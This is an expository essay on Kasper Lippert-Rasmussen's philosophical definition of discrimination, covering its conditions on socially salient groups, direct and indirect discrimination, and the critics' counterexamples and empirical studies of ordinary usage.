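# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's Definition of Discrimination in Born Free and Equal?

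## The book and its notion of generic discrimination

To discriminate against people, in the everyday sense, is to treat them worse than others because of something about them, such as their race, sex or religion. Almost everyone agrees about the clearest cases, but not about cases such as a hospital that hires only non-smokers. People who agree that something is discrimination may still disagree about whether it is wrong, and why. *Born Free and Equal?*, by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a professor of political theory at Aarhus University in Denmark, is a philosophical study of these disagreements. Oxford University Press published it in December 2013 with a 2014 imprint, so scholars cite it under both years.

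In *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen asks three questions, one in each part of the book: what discrimination is, what makes it wrong when it is wrong, and what to do about it. Part I analyses the concept, including indirect and statistical discrimination. Part II examines rival explanations of why discrimination is wrong and defends one based on harm. Part III covers practical problems, including racial profiling, punishment and choices in private life. In a review of the book, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2014) wrote that she knew of no other developed analysis of what discrimination is, though there were several of what makes it wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen had written on the subject before. He published an article called *The Badness of Discrimination* in 2006, and most clauses of the definition already appear in his Danish article *Diskrimination* (2007).

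### The three conditions

The definition starts from a deliberately thin base, discrimination "in the generic sense". Jules Holroyd (2017), in *The social psychology of discrimination*, reproduces the full text. In plainer words, an agent X discriminates against Y in relation to Z by doing something if and only if:

- (i) there is a property P that Y has, or that X believes Y has, and that Z lacks, or that X believes Z lacks;
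- (ii) in doing it, X treats Y worse than X treats Z, or worse than X would treat Z;
- (iii) X treats Y worse because Y has P and Z does not, or because X believes so.

X can be a person, but in the 2007 article Lippert-Rasmussen also allows groups, institutions and practices. P can be any property. For example, an employer may refuse to consider applicants without the required degree. If Y lacks the degree and Z has it, P is the lack of a degree. The employer rejects Y but considers Z because Y lacks the degree, so all three conditions hold. They also hold for a judge who convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, where P is guilt and the worse treatment is conviction. Both agents discriminate in the generic sense, but neither does anything wrong. Generic discrimination, Lippert-Rasmussen argues, carries "not even a presumption" of wrongdoing. The philosophical work lies in deciding what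 to add to this minimal notion.

Conditions (i) and (iii) refer to belief so that the definition covers discrimination based on a mistake. If an employer fires someone because of a mistaken belief that the person is a woman, the employer has still committed sex discrimination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* notes with reference to the book. The 2007 wording required that Y actually have the property, so it would not have counted this case as discrimination.

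### Worse than whom, and in what way

Condition (ii) makes discrimination what the book calls "essentially comparative". Lippert-Rasmussen explains this by contrasting discrimination with oppression. A government accused of discriminating against one group can rebut the charge by showing that it treats everyone else just as badly, but the same defence would not rebut a charge of oppression.

The words "or would treat" allow the definition to cover a workplace with only women in it. If the boss fires one of them because she is a woman, he seems to discriminate, even though there is no man whom he treats better. The definition counts this as discrimination because he would have kept a man in her position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Gardner drew a different lesson from such cases. He compared the woman's actual situation with the one she would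 be in if she were a man, which requires no second person. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen has replied that other people remain useful even then, because the way a boss treats actual men is evidence of how he would have treated her if she were a man. Both readings give the same verdict in the all-female workplace, and the case refutes only a cruder view that requires an actual person who fared better.

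It is harder to say what counts as treating someone worse. A charity that serves the same pork soup to Christian, Jewish and Muslim homeless people treats them alike under one description, and treats the Jews and Muslims worse under another. Lippert-Rasmussen concedes in the 2007 article that the choice between such descriptions ultimately depends on which values and norms are correct. This concession is notable because the definition is meant to be morally neutral, yet applying condition (ii) requires some evaluation, even though the condition does not imply that worse treatment is wrong. Holroyd raises a related difficulty from psychology. In a 1995 experiment, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson told some students that a test would measure their intellectual ability. Black students in this group did worse than white students, but the gap did not appear among students told that the test did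 not measure ability. Everyone in the first group heard the same words, but the words evoked a damaging stereotype for only some of them. Holroyd finds that ordinary usage does not clearly settle whether speaking those words treats the black students worse, and concludes that the notion of treatment needs more work.

Being treated worse is also different from ending up worse off. The Nazis treated Jews worse than others, Lippert-Rasmussen observes, and that includes the Jews who fled to the United States and ended up better off than if they had stayed in Europe. Similarly, an employer in Nazi Germany might refuse to hire Jews and so lead some of them to emigrate and survive. He would have unintentionally benefited them enormously, but he would clearly have discriminated against them. The book handles such cases by distinguishing local from global disadvantage. These applicants were worse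 off in one respect, the job, but better off overall, and discrimination requires only local disadvantage.

In a 2007 example, Lippert-Rasmussen describes a grant-making fund that favours white men but occasionally supports other people. These others are no worse off than if the fund did not exist. They may also be no worse off than if it were fair, since a fair fund might have attracted far less money. They can still complain of discrimination, because the fund treats their applications worse than those of white men.

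Some philosophers deny that discrimination requires a disadvantage. One argument is based on paternalism, as when a state bars women from a job that it considers too dangerous for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies convincingly that although the ban may leave women better off overall, it takes away their authority over a decision that is theirs to make, which is a local disadvantage. Oscar Horta has pointed to people who hold a discriminatory belief and never act on it. The encyclopedia replies that such people are disposed to act on the belief, and that the risk this creates for others is itself a disadvantage. This stretches condition (ii) a good deal, since X has not yet done anything to Y. It would be simpler to say that the belief is prejudiced and that no discrimination has occurred so far.

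### Why wrongness is not part of the definition

The examples of the judge and the employer show that the generic notion covers much more than people have in mind when they object to discrimination. One could narrow it by requiring that P be irrelevant to the decision, or by requiring that the worse treatment be morally objectionable, which yields a moralised definition. Lippert-Rasmussen rejects both requirements.

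Nepotism counts against each of them. A university rector who appoints a relative as director over a far better qualified applicant wrongly acts on an irrelevant consideration, yet people do not usually call this discrimination against everyone outside the rector's family. The book's other case, which Luara Ferracioli's review of *Born Free and Equal?* quotes at length, concerns Xavier, an admissions officer at an Ivy League university. Xavier has an odd fondness for people from Omaha, especially those who did well in high-school sports and live in a county with an "s" in its name. Yvonne fits this description and Zack does not, so Xavier unjustly admits her. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that Zack has suffered an injustice, but not discrimination in the relevant sense. It would have been discrimination in that sense if Xavier had preferred Yvonne because she was white and Zack was black. Lippert-Rasmussen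 therefore adds to the generic notion a restriction to socially salient groups, roughly those whose membership shapes social life in many settings.

These two cases show that wrongful worse treatment is not always discrimination, but they leave open whether discrimination is always wrongful. Someone could accept both verdicts and still define discrimination as *wrongful* worse treatment of people as members of such groups. The arguments that bear on this definition are in the 2007 article. If wrongness is part of what "discrimination" means, nobody can explain why an act is wrong by calling it discrimination. A neutral word also makes better sense of some disputes. For example, people can agree that putting older patients further back in a hospital queue is age discrimination but disagree about whether it is unjust.

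Another example is an unprejudiced shopkeeper in the American South of the 1950s who hires a white applicant over a black one because he knows that many customers would otherwise stay away. Most people would call that discrimination. But suppose that hiring the black applicant would bankrupt him within a month, that he could not then pay his seriously ill children's medical bills, and that any black assistants he hired would soon lose their jobs and face violence from the Ku Klux Klan. It is then no longer obvious that he acts wrongly. On a moralised definition, it is therefore no longer obvious that he discriminates, which seems the wrong result.

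Ferracioli is unpersuaded that discrimination should be defined in morally neutral terms. She writes that in public debate about workplaces or racial profiling, people use the word for practices they consider wrong at least on the face of it, and call harmless practices "differential treatment". It would sound strange for an able-bodied passenger to complain that reserving a bus seat for disabled people discriminates against him. She compares the book's procedure to starting a study of sexism with a morally neutral definition and then asking which kinds of sexism are wrong. She thinks the natural course is to start with differential treatment of the sexes, such as separate public toilets, and ask when it becomes sexism.

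The bus seat is a weak example, because the book's full definition also requires, roughly, either a pattern of acts that leaves the group worse off or a hostile motive, and reserved seats plausibly involve neither. The analogy with sexism is stronger. Ferracioli also requires only *prima facie* wrongness, a real moral objection that other considerations may outweigh, and the shopkeeper's conduct could be wrong in that sense however desperate his position. She grants that philosophers can address the moral questions under either definition, but worries that people outside philosophy will not follow a usage so far from their own. In *On the Very Concept of Discrimination* (2025), Marion Godman makes the related argument that key political concepts themselves, more than the principles that use them, need stable public acceptance.

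Hellman questions the order of Lippert-Rasmussen's inquiry because she does not see how he can exclude traits such as freckles without relying on some view of what makes discrimination wrong. She suggests that perhaps one should begin with undisputed cases, such as racial segregation in American public institutions, work out why they were wrong, and use the answer to decide which other practices belong with them. Hellman admits that this proposal is controversial too. It would also make affirmative action awkward to discuss, since some of its defenders call it permissible discrimination and others say it is not discrimination.

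Lippert-Rasmussen's position is somewhat closer to his critics' than the word "neutral" implies. He wants a definition that works as a "good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "quasi-moralized". This also exposes him to criticism from the opposite side, since Benjamin Eidelson warns that philosophers who adjust a definition to fit the cases they find wrong may bring in moral assumptions without examining them.

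### What ordinary speakers mean

Both sides appeal to ordinary usage, but until recently neither had measured it. In *What is the folk concept of discrimination?*, Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about comparison. Simone Sommer Degn, one of the co-authors, describes the design in the dissertation *Discrimination of the People, by the People, against the People* (2023). The polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample of 2,024 Danes. Each participant read two short stories, one about ethnicity and hiring at a school and one about gender and promotion in an organisation, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the decision was discriminatory. The researchers varied whether the story included a better-treated rival, and whether the rival and the decision-maker belonged to the same group as the person who lost out.

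Respondents were more likely to call a decision discriminatory when the story had no better-treated rival, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among stories that did have a rival, ratings of discrimination were higher when the rival came from a different group, as predicted. Mentioning someone from the majority group who had not applied also raised the ratings. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that any mention of a contrasting group makes people think of discrimination. A decision-maker from a different group raised the ratings for ethnicity but made no difference for gender, which counts against the idea that people cannot discriminate against members of their own group.

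If discrimination needs no comparison, its wrongness cannot lie in treating people as unequals, so the first result matters for more than the definition. But it does not refute condition (ii), which requires only a comparison with how the decision-maker would treat someone else, and readers can easily imagine that even when a story includes no rival. The ratings were also low, with five of the eight gender stories averaging below 2.5, so the study mostly shows which decisions people were less reluctant to call discriminatory. In Degn's own experiment with 1,487 Americans, a hiring story that mentioned the employer's mild dislike of women as employees averaged 6.52 out of 7. Degn suggests that the stated attitude made the difference, or that Danes use the word more cautiously.

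The evidence on moralised definitions is less favourable to the book. In *Wrongful discrimination*, Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) asked whether "discrimination" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They first examined news articles since 2010. The adjectives most often joined to "discriminatory" with "and" had an average sentiment of −0.512 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.109 for "selective". In the early nineteenth century, Americans wrote of "nice discrimination", meaning fine judgement. "Unjust discrimination" spread from the 1860s and declined from the 1930s, as "racial discrimination" took over. Willemsen and colleagues infer that the noun had by then come to express disapproval on its own, which made "unjust" redundant.

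They then ran two experiments. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how contradictory it sounds to call a policy or behaviour discriminatory "but not morally wrong", or to call it discriminatory and add that one means nothing negative by it.

| Experiment | Participants | Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,019 | Policy is discriminatory, but not morally wrong | 6.02 |
| First | 1,019 | Behaviour is discriminatory, but not morally wrong | 5.05 |
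| Second | 1,256 | Discriminatory, but not morally wrong | 6.00 |
| Second | 1,256 | Selective, but not morally wrong | 2.46 |
| Second | 1,256 | Racist, sexist or homophobic, but not morally wrong | 7.23 |
| Second | 1,256 | Unfair, disrespectful or offensive, but not morally wrong | 3.81 |

Willemsen and colleagues conclude that the word no longer has a purely descriptive use. The comparison with "unfair" supports them, since people found it easier to accept that something could be unfair without being morally wrong than that it could be discriminatory without being morally wrong. But a flat contradiction would not produce an average rating of about 6 out of 9 with a standard deviation close to 3, and the rating of 5.05 for behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint of the scale. Many English speakers evidently still hear the neutral sense. The participants also judged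 sentences without a story to give them context. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that later studies present people with specific examples of supposedly neutral discrimination, and a dispute like the one over older patients in the hospital queue would be an obvious first example.

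## Group discrimination and socially salient groups

Lippert-Rasmussen narrows the generic notion with two further conditions and calls whatever meets all five "group discrimination". Condition (iv) requires the property P to be membership of a socially salient group to which Z does not belong. Condition (v) concerns the type of act and the agent's motive.

### Which groups are socially salient

Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if people's perception of who belongs to it is "important to the structure of social interactions" in a wide range of settings (p. 30). Women are such a group because being perceived as a woman affects a person's prospects at work, dating life, medical care and safety. Being perceived as a dentist matters in the dental surgery and at dental conventions but almost nowhere else, so a landlord who refuses to let flats to dentists discriminates only in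 the generic sense.

Lippert-Rasmussen had already defined salience in nearly the same words in *Private Discrimination* (2006), where he gave skill at making widgets and green eyes as examples of traits that are not salient. Green eyes are easy to see but make almost no difference to how others deal with a person, so a visible trait need not be salient. Some group memberships, by contrast, are invisible at first meeting but matter a great deal once people learn of them. The article also mentions a rival account by H. E. Baber, on which a trait is salient to the extent that people think it predicts or explains beliefs, tastes or character. Lippert-Rasmussen expects the two accounts to agree in most cases, but he notes that a group can shape social life even if nobody draws such conclusions about its members.

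Condition (iv) covers advantaged and disadvantaged groups alike. Being seen as a man shapes social life as much as being seen as a woman does, so an employer who rejects a man because he is a man meets the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a group-disadvantage view, on which people can be discriminated against only for belonging to a historically disadvantaged group, one of the worst-off groups, or a group whose members have often suffered discrimination. This view fits the idea that people who worry about sex or race discrimination mainly have women and black people in mind. But it implies that nobody can discriminate against men as such in a society where men are advantaged, which many people would reject.

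The encyclopedia also objects that the group-disadvantage view covers too much. Low intelligence is associated with poverty, yet it seems odd to say that a university discriminates when it rejects applicants for low intelligence. The salience view does not obviously avoid this problem. How clever people seem affects their schooling, work, friendships and choice of partner, so the less intelligent may well count as a salient group. Lippert-Rasmussen could accept this result more easily than most, since he does not think that group discrimination is always wrong.

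### The fifth condition

Condition (v) offers three alternatives, and an act needs to meet only one of them:

- there are many acts of the relevant type, and this makes people with P, or some subgroup of them, worse off relative to others;
- many acts of that type would make people with P worse off relative to others;
- X acts out of animosity or dislike towards people with P, or out of a belief that they are inferior or should not mix with others.

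Lippert-Rasmussen supports adding a fifth condition with the example of a man who turns down another man because he is a man, even though the two love each other. He treats the other man worse than he would treat a woman, because of his sex, so conditions (i) to (iv) hold. Yet Lippert-Rasmussen finds it "very strained" to call this discrimination. It would be just as strained to say that gay and straight people discriminate against each other whenever they decline each other's advances. He argues that such refusals, however common, do not by themselves leave either group worse off relative to the other.

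A condition based only on patterns of harm would exclude too much, as a second case shows. In a Protestant and fiercely anti-Catholic society, a single Catholic employer refuses to hire Protestants because he hates them. Protestants can work for everyone else, so he does not make them worse off as a group, but he surely discriminates. The second alternative might already cover him, since Protestants would suffer if many employers did the same. But because Protestants are the dominant group, it could take an enormous number of refusals to leave them worse off than Catholics. The third alternative makes that calculation unnecessary, because his hatred is enough for it to apply. It also distinguishes between refusals that look the same from outside, since a straight man who turns down a gay man discriminates if he does so because he thinks gay people are inferior, but not if he is simply not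 attracted to him.

The first two alternatives depend heavily on what counts as the "relevant type" of act. The man's act in the love story belongs to a harmless type if it is described simply as declining a suitor. But it can also be described as refusing someone he loves because they are of the same sex. If many men in a society did this, gay men, a subgroup of men, would plausibly be worse off than other people, and the first alternative would hold. That may be the right verdict about such a society, but the wording of the condition does not settle which description to use.

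Lippert-Rasmussen wants a definition that indicates wrongness without guaranteeing it, and these additions serve that aim. An act that meets all five conditions is probably wrong, but we still have to examine it to know whether it is.

Ferracioli's example of a reserved bus seat, which she thinks must count as discrimination under the book's definition, is a useful test of condition (v). The first four conditions seem to hold, since the bus company denies able-bodied passengers the seat because they are not disabled, and disability is socially salient. The company does not dislike able-bodied people or think them inferior, so the third alternative fails. The other two depend on what "worse off relative to others" means. If it means that a group ends up worse off than others, reserved seats do not count as discrimination, because able-bodied people can still travel more easily than disabled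 people. Ferracioli is right if it means only that a group's position worsens relative to others, because able-bodied passengers do lose a little.

The first reading suits the book's aim better, since narrowing a gap of this kind is poor evidence of wrongdoing. Its drawback is that it makes the full definition less even-handed between groups than condition (iv) alone. Even many acts against an advantaged group may leave that group ahead, so an act against one of its members will often count as discrimination only if the agent is hostile or contemptuous.

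### Is the restriction to salient groups arbitrary?

Hellman objects that Lippert-Rasmussen cannot exclude traits such as freckles without a theory of what makes discrimination wrong. Her objection reflects her view that discrimination may be what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called an "interpretive concept". People who use such a concept have roughly the same examples in mind but disagree about the values at stake, so nobody can settle its boundaries without taking a side on those values.

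The best reply is that people can use an indicator of wrongness without a theory of wrongness, just as doctors used fever as a sign of illness long before they knew what caused either. People can agree that worse treatment based on race or sex is usually wrong, and usually does more damage than worse treatment based on freckles, while disagreeing about why it is wrong. Whether a group is salient is then a factual question about how people interact. On this reply, Hellman is still partly right, because moral judgements guided the choice of salience as an indicator. The reply is also weaker where those judgements conflict, as they do over affirmative action, the practice of favouring members of disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions.

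Frej Klem Thomsen argues in *But Some Groups Are More Equal Than Others* (2013) that restricting discrimination to particular groups is morally arbitrary. Other things being equal, he sees no reason why firing a woman because her first name has three syllables should be less serious than firing her because she is black or Muslim. In a 2011 draft of the article, he examines the most promising defence of the restriction, that acts against salient groups do extra harm. They add to the burdens of people who are already deprived, and they can discourage a whole group. By contrast, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander observed that one employer's preference for redheads is unlikely to change what blondes and brunettes expect from life.

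Thomsen accepts that these harms are real but denies that they justify limiting the concept of discrimination to salient groups. They would do so only if acts against salient groups alone could cross some threshold of harm. But rejecting an emotionally fragile job applicant over some trivial trait, and publicizing the reason, could do more harm than a routine act of sexism. Thomsen also sees no reason to set a threshold, because harm comes in degrees. He writes that it would be "ethical alchemy" if one more act of the same kind turned a collection of harmless oddities into discrimination.

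This argument succeeds against anyone who thinks the restriction marks a sharp moral boundary, but Lippert-Rasmussen does not. In *The Badness of Discrimination*, he wrote that an employer's preference for green eyes can be as bad as genuine discrimination and can reflect an equally corrupt character. He excluded it because such quirks seldom do serious harm. Thomsen acknowledges in a footnote that Lippert-Rasmussen is not really his target, since the restriction to salient groups is a convention based on which cases tend to be seriously harmful. Thomsen is undecided about whether the convention is useful. It directs attention to the cases that are likely to be worst, but it may lead people to overlook other cases that should count as discrimination.

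### Cases that the condition leaves out

Ferracioli's main counterexample varies the book's story about the admissions officer who favours people from Omaha. Xavier now chairs a search committee and dislikes people with attached ear lobes. Zack has such ear lobes and a slightly better CV than Yvonne, but Xavier hires Yvonne because he fears feeling uncomfortable around Zack. Ferracioli thinks Xavier clearly discriminates against Zack, even though people with attached ear lobes are not a salient group. Since Xavier's dislike meets condition (v), only condition (iv) excludes the case.

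Lippert-Rasmussen can say of Zack's case, as he does of the Omaha case, that it is an injustice and generic discrimination but not group discrimination. But the two cases feel different. In the Omaha case, Xavier is fond of one applicant, whereas in Zack's case he is averse to a feature of Zack's body and does not want to be near him, which is much closer to racial prejudice. Thomsen similarly doubts that anyone would be surprised if a man complained of discrimination because his employer fired him for having a first name that starts with "F". The Danish survey of ordinary usage does not settle the matter, because its stories concerned only ethnicity and gender. Ordinary usage therefore gives condition (iv) rather weak support. A better defence is that Zack can expect fair treatment from the next employer, while someone who faces a widespread prejudice cannot, and a concept that marks this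 difference is useful.

Nethanel Lipshitz, a philosopher interviewed on the podcast *Elucidations*, offers three more cases. In the first, someone treats a person worse for being asexual (roughly, having little or no sexual desire). In the second, the victim is the only member of a religion he invented. In the third, someone cannot stand disabled black lesbian women but would not mistreat a person with only one or two of these characteristics. Lipshitz considers all three cases wrongful discrimination, although none of the victims is singled out for belonging to a group that is itself socially salient.

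The third case is the easiest for the book to handle. The victim is treated as she is partly because of her race, sex, sexuality and disability. Each of these is salient by itself, and condition (iii) does not require that P be the agent's only reason. The inventor of the religion may have suffered for being a religious outsider, and religious difference is salient, but this answer fails if the agent objects only to that particular creed. Asexuality is the hardest case. It is arguably already salient, because the expectation that adults will find a partner affects much of social life. But if it is not, the definition implies that a new prejudice against a little-known group becomes group discrimination only once the group is better known. Lipshitz reasonably objects that the group's members should not have to wait until then for their treatment to count.

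Lipshitz argues more generally that discrimination is wrong because it violates the equal moral status of all human beings. Someone who treats another person as inferior violates that status whatever the reason. Even a shopkeeper who charges one customer ten times the normal price for cigarettes, on an impulse he cannot explain, would probably be discriminating. Lipshitz can still explain why mistreatment based on race is usually worse, since it expresses a belief in inferiority more clearly and adds to the oppression of a group. But his account makes discrimination very broad. It also depends on his view of why discrimination is wrong, which Lippert-Rasmussen does not share because he explains the wrong in terms of harm.

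### What happens without a restriction

Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, also defines discrimination without requiring salient groups. He defines it as differential treatment that has a special connection to ascribing a property, of any kind, to one person and not to another. On such a view, a restaurant owner who turns away Scorpios discriminates against them.

Andrew Altman, who wrote an earlier *Discrimination* entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this covers too many wrongs. Most murderers perceive some difference between their victims and other people, but people usually call a murder discriminatory only if it is a hate crime. A thief may rob one house rather than the neighbour's because its owner has taken fewer precautions, but that distinction has little to do with why the theft is wrong. Altman considers a reply on Eidelson's behalf,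 that a salience condition excludes too much. It would exclude an employer who hires by hair colour in a society where hair colour has no wider importance. Altman regards that employer as a marginal case, because the concept of discrimination is valuable for identifying injustices that follow salient categories, which have been among the most widespread and serious in history.

Some of this dispute is about which notion should be called simply "discrimination". Lippert-Rasmussen keeps both a generic notion, which covers the thief and the employer who hires by hair colour, and a notion of group discrimination, which covers the injustices that concern Altman.

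One could also restrict the traits to those that people cannot change, which avoids mentioning social life, but the resulting list is implausible. It excludes a religion that a convert chose and could leave, even though she can still suffer religious discrimination, and it includes the sum of the digits in a person's year of birth.

Eidelson's warning about hidden moral assumptions applies to every restriction of this kind, most clearly to condition (v). Lippert-Rasmussen added that condition because it seemed strained to say that the man in the love story discriminates, and it may seem strained mainly because his refusal seems innocent. In the book's defence, the assumption is not hidden, since Lippert-Rasmussen says he wants an indicator of wrongness. Readers who want to keep definition separate from moral inquiry can also use the generic notion alone. But the definition of group discrimination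 cannot serve as independent evidence that refusals like this one are innocent, because Lippert-Rasmussen designed it to exclude them.

### Groups made in a laboratory

Psychologists can create groups that matter to people only during an experiment. Holroyd describes studies that grouped people only by whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots shown to them in an earlier task. When they later allocated rewards, they typically favoured their own group and tried to maximise the difference between the two groups. Other researchers used groups defined only by team colour. Overestimating dots does not affect social life in general, so none of this is group discrimination as the book defines it.

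Holroyd suggests that anyone who wants the definition to cover these experiments could say that a group is salient *in a context* if perceived membership of it is important to interactions in that context. Dot-estimators would then be salient only in the laboratory. Philosophers could treat bias inside and outside the laboratory as the same phenomenon, since the same psychological mechanism produces both. Holroyd does not insist on this change and presents it as a choice about what the concept should cover.

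The change would make condition (iv) very easy to meet. Skill at making widgets is important to interactions in a widget factory, and having a degree is important in many job interviews, so the condition would no longer exclude the ordinary selection of qualified applicants. Condition (v) would then be mainly responsible for separating discrimination from ordinary selection, and it is poorly suited to that. Rejecting unskilled applicants often leaves unskilled people worse off, so the widget manufacturer would meet it. The dot-estimators might not, because each group favours its own members and neither need end up worse off than the other or dislike it.

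It seems better to keep the book's definition and treat in-group favouritism as one cause of discrimination. Holroyd cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson on people's tendency to find members of their own group more credible. When this tendency follows racial lines, it adds to disadvantages that black people already face, but it adds to no existing disadvantage when the groups are based on how people count dots. The issue also arises outside psychology, since algorithms can sort people into groups that have no wider social meaning.

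### A condition that is no longer standard

Altman's entry presented social salience as part of "standard accounts" of discrimination. It mentioned Eidelson's challenge but used the condition throughout. Lipshitz reads its definition aloud on the podcast and calls the restriction to socially salient groups part of today's "orthodoxy". He adds that academic papers from the mid to late 1940s accepted that wrongful discrimination could be based on any individual feature.

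The encyclopedia replaced Altman's entry in 2026. The new entry starts from a generic definition that allows any trait, then presents salience as one proposal alongside the unrestricted view, the appeal to traits that people cannot change, and the group-disadvantage view. It gives counterexamples to each of the other three but none specifically to salience, so it no longer treats the condition as the default but does not refute it. Lippert-Rasmussen's 2025 book *Wrongful Discrimination* keeps the condition, still treating group discrimination as differentiating between people because they belong to different socially salient groups.

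## Direct and indirect discrimination, and what makes them wrong

Condition (iii) of the definition requires that X treat Y worse *because* Y has the property P. Lippert-Rasmussen reads "because" in two ways to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination.

### Acting because of someone's group

In direct discrimination, part of X's "direct, motivating reason" (p. 37) for the act is the thought that Y has P and Z does not. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone to act, and it need not involve prejudice. Lippert-Rasmussen's Danish article *Er indirekte diskrimination uretfærdig?* (2023) gives the example of a restaurant that turns away ethnic-minority waiters only because its guests prefer ethnic Danes. The owner may have nothing against minorities, but their ethnicity is still his reason for rejecting them.

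This reading also covers disguised exclusion. In *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* (2015), Thomsen imagines a factory owner who wants to fire his female workers but knows that the law forbids it. He therefore installs assembly lines that only tall people can operate, and fires everyone who is too short. Since his reason is the workers' sex, he discriminates against women directly, with height as his means. (In 2025 Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a third category, non-direct discrimination, for some other cases that work through proxies.)

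Implicit bias is harder to classify. Holroyd tests the book's reading on the "shooter bias" experiments, in which participants saw pictures of black and white men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a mobile phone, and had to "shoot" only the armed men. They shot armed black men faster and more often than armed white men, and were more likely to shoot an unarmed man by mistake if he was black. Holroyd takes it as uncontroversial that such behaviour is discrimination. Yet many people who show this bias would sincerely deny that a man's being black is any reason to shoot him.

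Whether the book's reading covers the participants depends on what a motivating reason is. In a broad sense, which Holroyd takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, people have a motivating reason for an act if the act serves one of their motives, even one they are unaware of or would disown. The participants could then qualify, but someone has to identify the motive that the shooting serves. Holroyd mentions a hidden interest in preserving racial hierarchy or an interest in thinking quickly, but worries that philosophers would be inventing a motive to get the right verdict. In a narrower sense, a motivating reason is something the agent sees as counting in favour of the act. The participants' motivating reasons then have nothing to do with race, so the participants do not discriminate directly.

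Holroyd offers two repairs. The first adds an alternative to the book's reading, so that X also acts because of P if X's *categorising* Y as having P influences the act. This covers the shootings but complicates the definition, since an act can then be direct discrimination in two separate ways. The second drops motivating reasons and requires only that Y's having P explain what X does. It is simpler but too broad, because a person's race or sex can also explain why a neutral rule excludes her, which is indirect discrimination. Holroyd would therefore count only explanations that involve X's own psychology. With that restriction the two repairs differ little in practice, since categorising someone is a psychological event.

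Lippert-Rasmussen seems to have moved in the same direction. In his 2023 article, he requires only that X treat Y worse because X perceives Y as a member of a certain group, and he adds that X may not realise this. An evaluator who unknowingly gives less credit to publications by women would be an example.

None of this helps with another of Thomsen's cases. A factory owner tells a computer program to choose half his workers at random for dismissal, but a typing error makes it choose by sex, and all the women lose their jobs. The owner has neither acted on a thought about women nor categorised anyone. Thomsen finds it odd to deny that this is discrimination. Denying it seems acceptable as long as the owner corrects the mistake when he discovers it. If he refuses, that is a new act, and he may have discriminatory reasons for it.

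### Rules that do not mention the group

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or act puts one group at a disadvantage without picking people out by group. Thomsen illustrates it with an innocent version of the assembly-line case, in which the owner installs the new lines only to raise productivity, but they happen to require workers at least 175 cm tall. Suppose that men average 180 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm for both. The requirement then excludes about 24% of men and 92% of women. If the factory employs equal numbers of each, about 79% of the people it fires are women, and a man is ten times as likely as a woman to keep his job. With 15 men and 15 women, there is a 30% chance that every woman would lose her job.

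The book's definition of indirect discrimination requires more than such a disparity. The fact that Y has P must causally explain what X does, and it must do so because people often discriminate directly against those with P (p. 38). On this definition, as Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre (2020) puts it in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, indirect discrimination is "parasitic" on direct discrimination, and it could not exist in a society that had never had direct discrimination.

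*Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, fits this definition well. The company required a high-school education and a satisfactory score on an aptitude test, neither of which workers needed to do the jobs well. Because black applicants had long attended segregated schools, the requirements excluded them at a much higher rate than white applicants.

The height rule fits less well, because past mistreatment did not make women shorter than men. The rule would count as indirect discrimination only if something else linked it to direct discrimination, for example if engineers designed assembly lines for tall workers because factories had long refused to hire women. Many people would call the rule indirect discrimination without knowing whether such a link exists.

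Lippert-Rasmussen defends the historical condition with an example of a lottery. In a society with no past or present sex discrimination, someone treats people who draw even numbers worse than others, and by chance most of these people are women. He thinks this is not indirect discrimination, and that the charge of indirect discrimination would lose its special force if it applied to every inequality between salient groups. But the example gives the historical condition little support, since these women are not disadvantaged because they are women. A definition could exclude the case without mentioning history by requiring a causal link between group membership and disadvantage.

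The condition also limits who can be a victim of indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination can target men as well as women, but indirect discrimination can affect only groups that have suffered direct discrimination, and only when their present disadvantage is suitably related to it. For instance, if rules on access to children after divorce put fathers at a disadvantage, this would be indirect discrimination only if the disadvantage grew out of direct discrimination against men.

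Cossette-Lefebvre rejects the condition because of an example from the legal scholar Oran Doyle. Laws against anal sex, and laws that recognised only opposite-sex couples, burdened gay men before they identified themselves as a group. Indirect discrimination against them therefore arguably came before direct discrimination against them as gay men. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that gay men were not yet a socially salient group, so the laws were unjust but not discriminatory. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a law oppressive enough to keep a group from becoming socially salient is, for that reason, not discriminatory.

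### Two rival views

Thomsen defines indirect discrimination without reference to history, as equal treatment that is disadvantageous. An agent indirectly discriminates against people with P if and only if:

- the agent treats them the same as people without P;
- the treatment affects a larger proportion of them badly, or affects them more severely;
- it is disadvantageous to them because they have P.

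On this view, treatment is equal if the agent can carry it out without distinguishing between the two groups. A council may send every child to a nearby school, so that black children, who mostly live near worse schools, get a worse education. Or hospitals may assign doctors without regard to sex, which shames patients whose religion forbids them to undress before a doctor of the opposite sex. The second example shows why Thomsen includes severity as well as proportion, since everyone receives the same care but only some patients are shamed by it.

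Thomsen's definition easily covers the height rule. Its drawback, as he admits, is that the same act can be both direct discrimination against short people and indirect discrimination against women. He doubts that limiting discrimination to salient groups would solve the problem, because a factory owner might fire the followers of one religion, all of whom happen to be women. But this overlap seems harmless, since the owner discriminates directly against the religious group and perhaps indirectly against women. The distinction remains clear as long as nobody discriminates both directly and indirectly against the *same* group by the same act, which is all Lippert-Rasmussen requires in his 2023 article.

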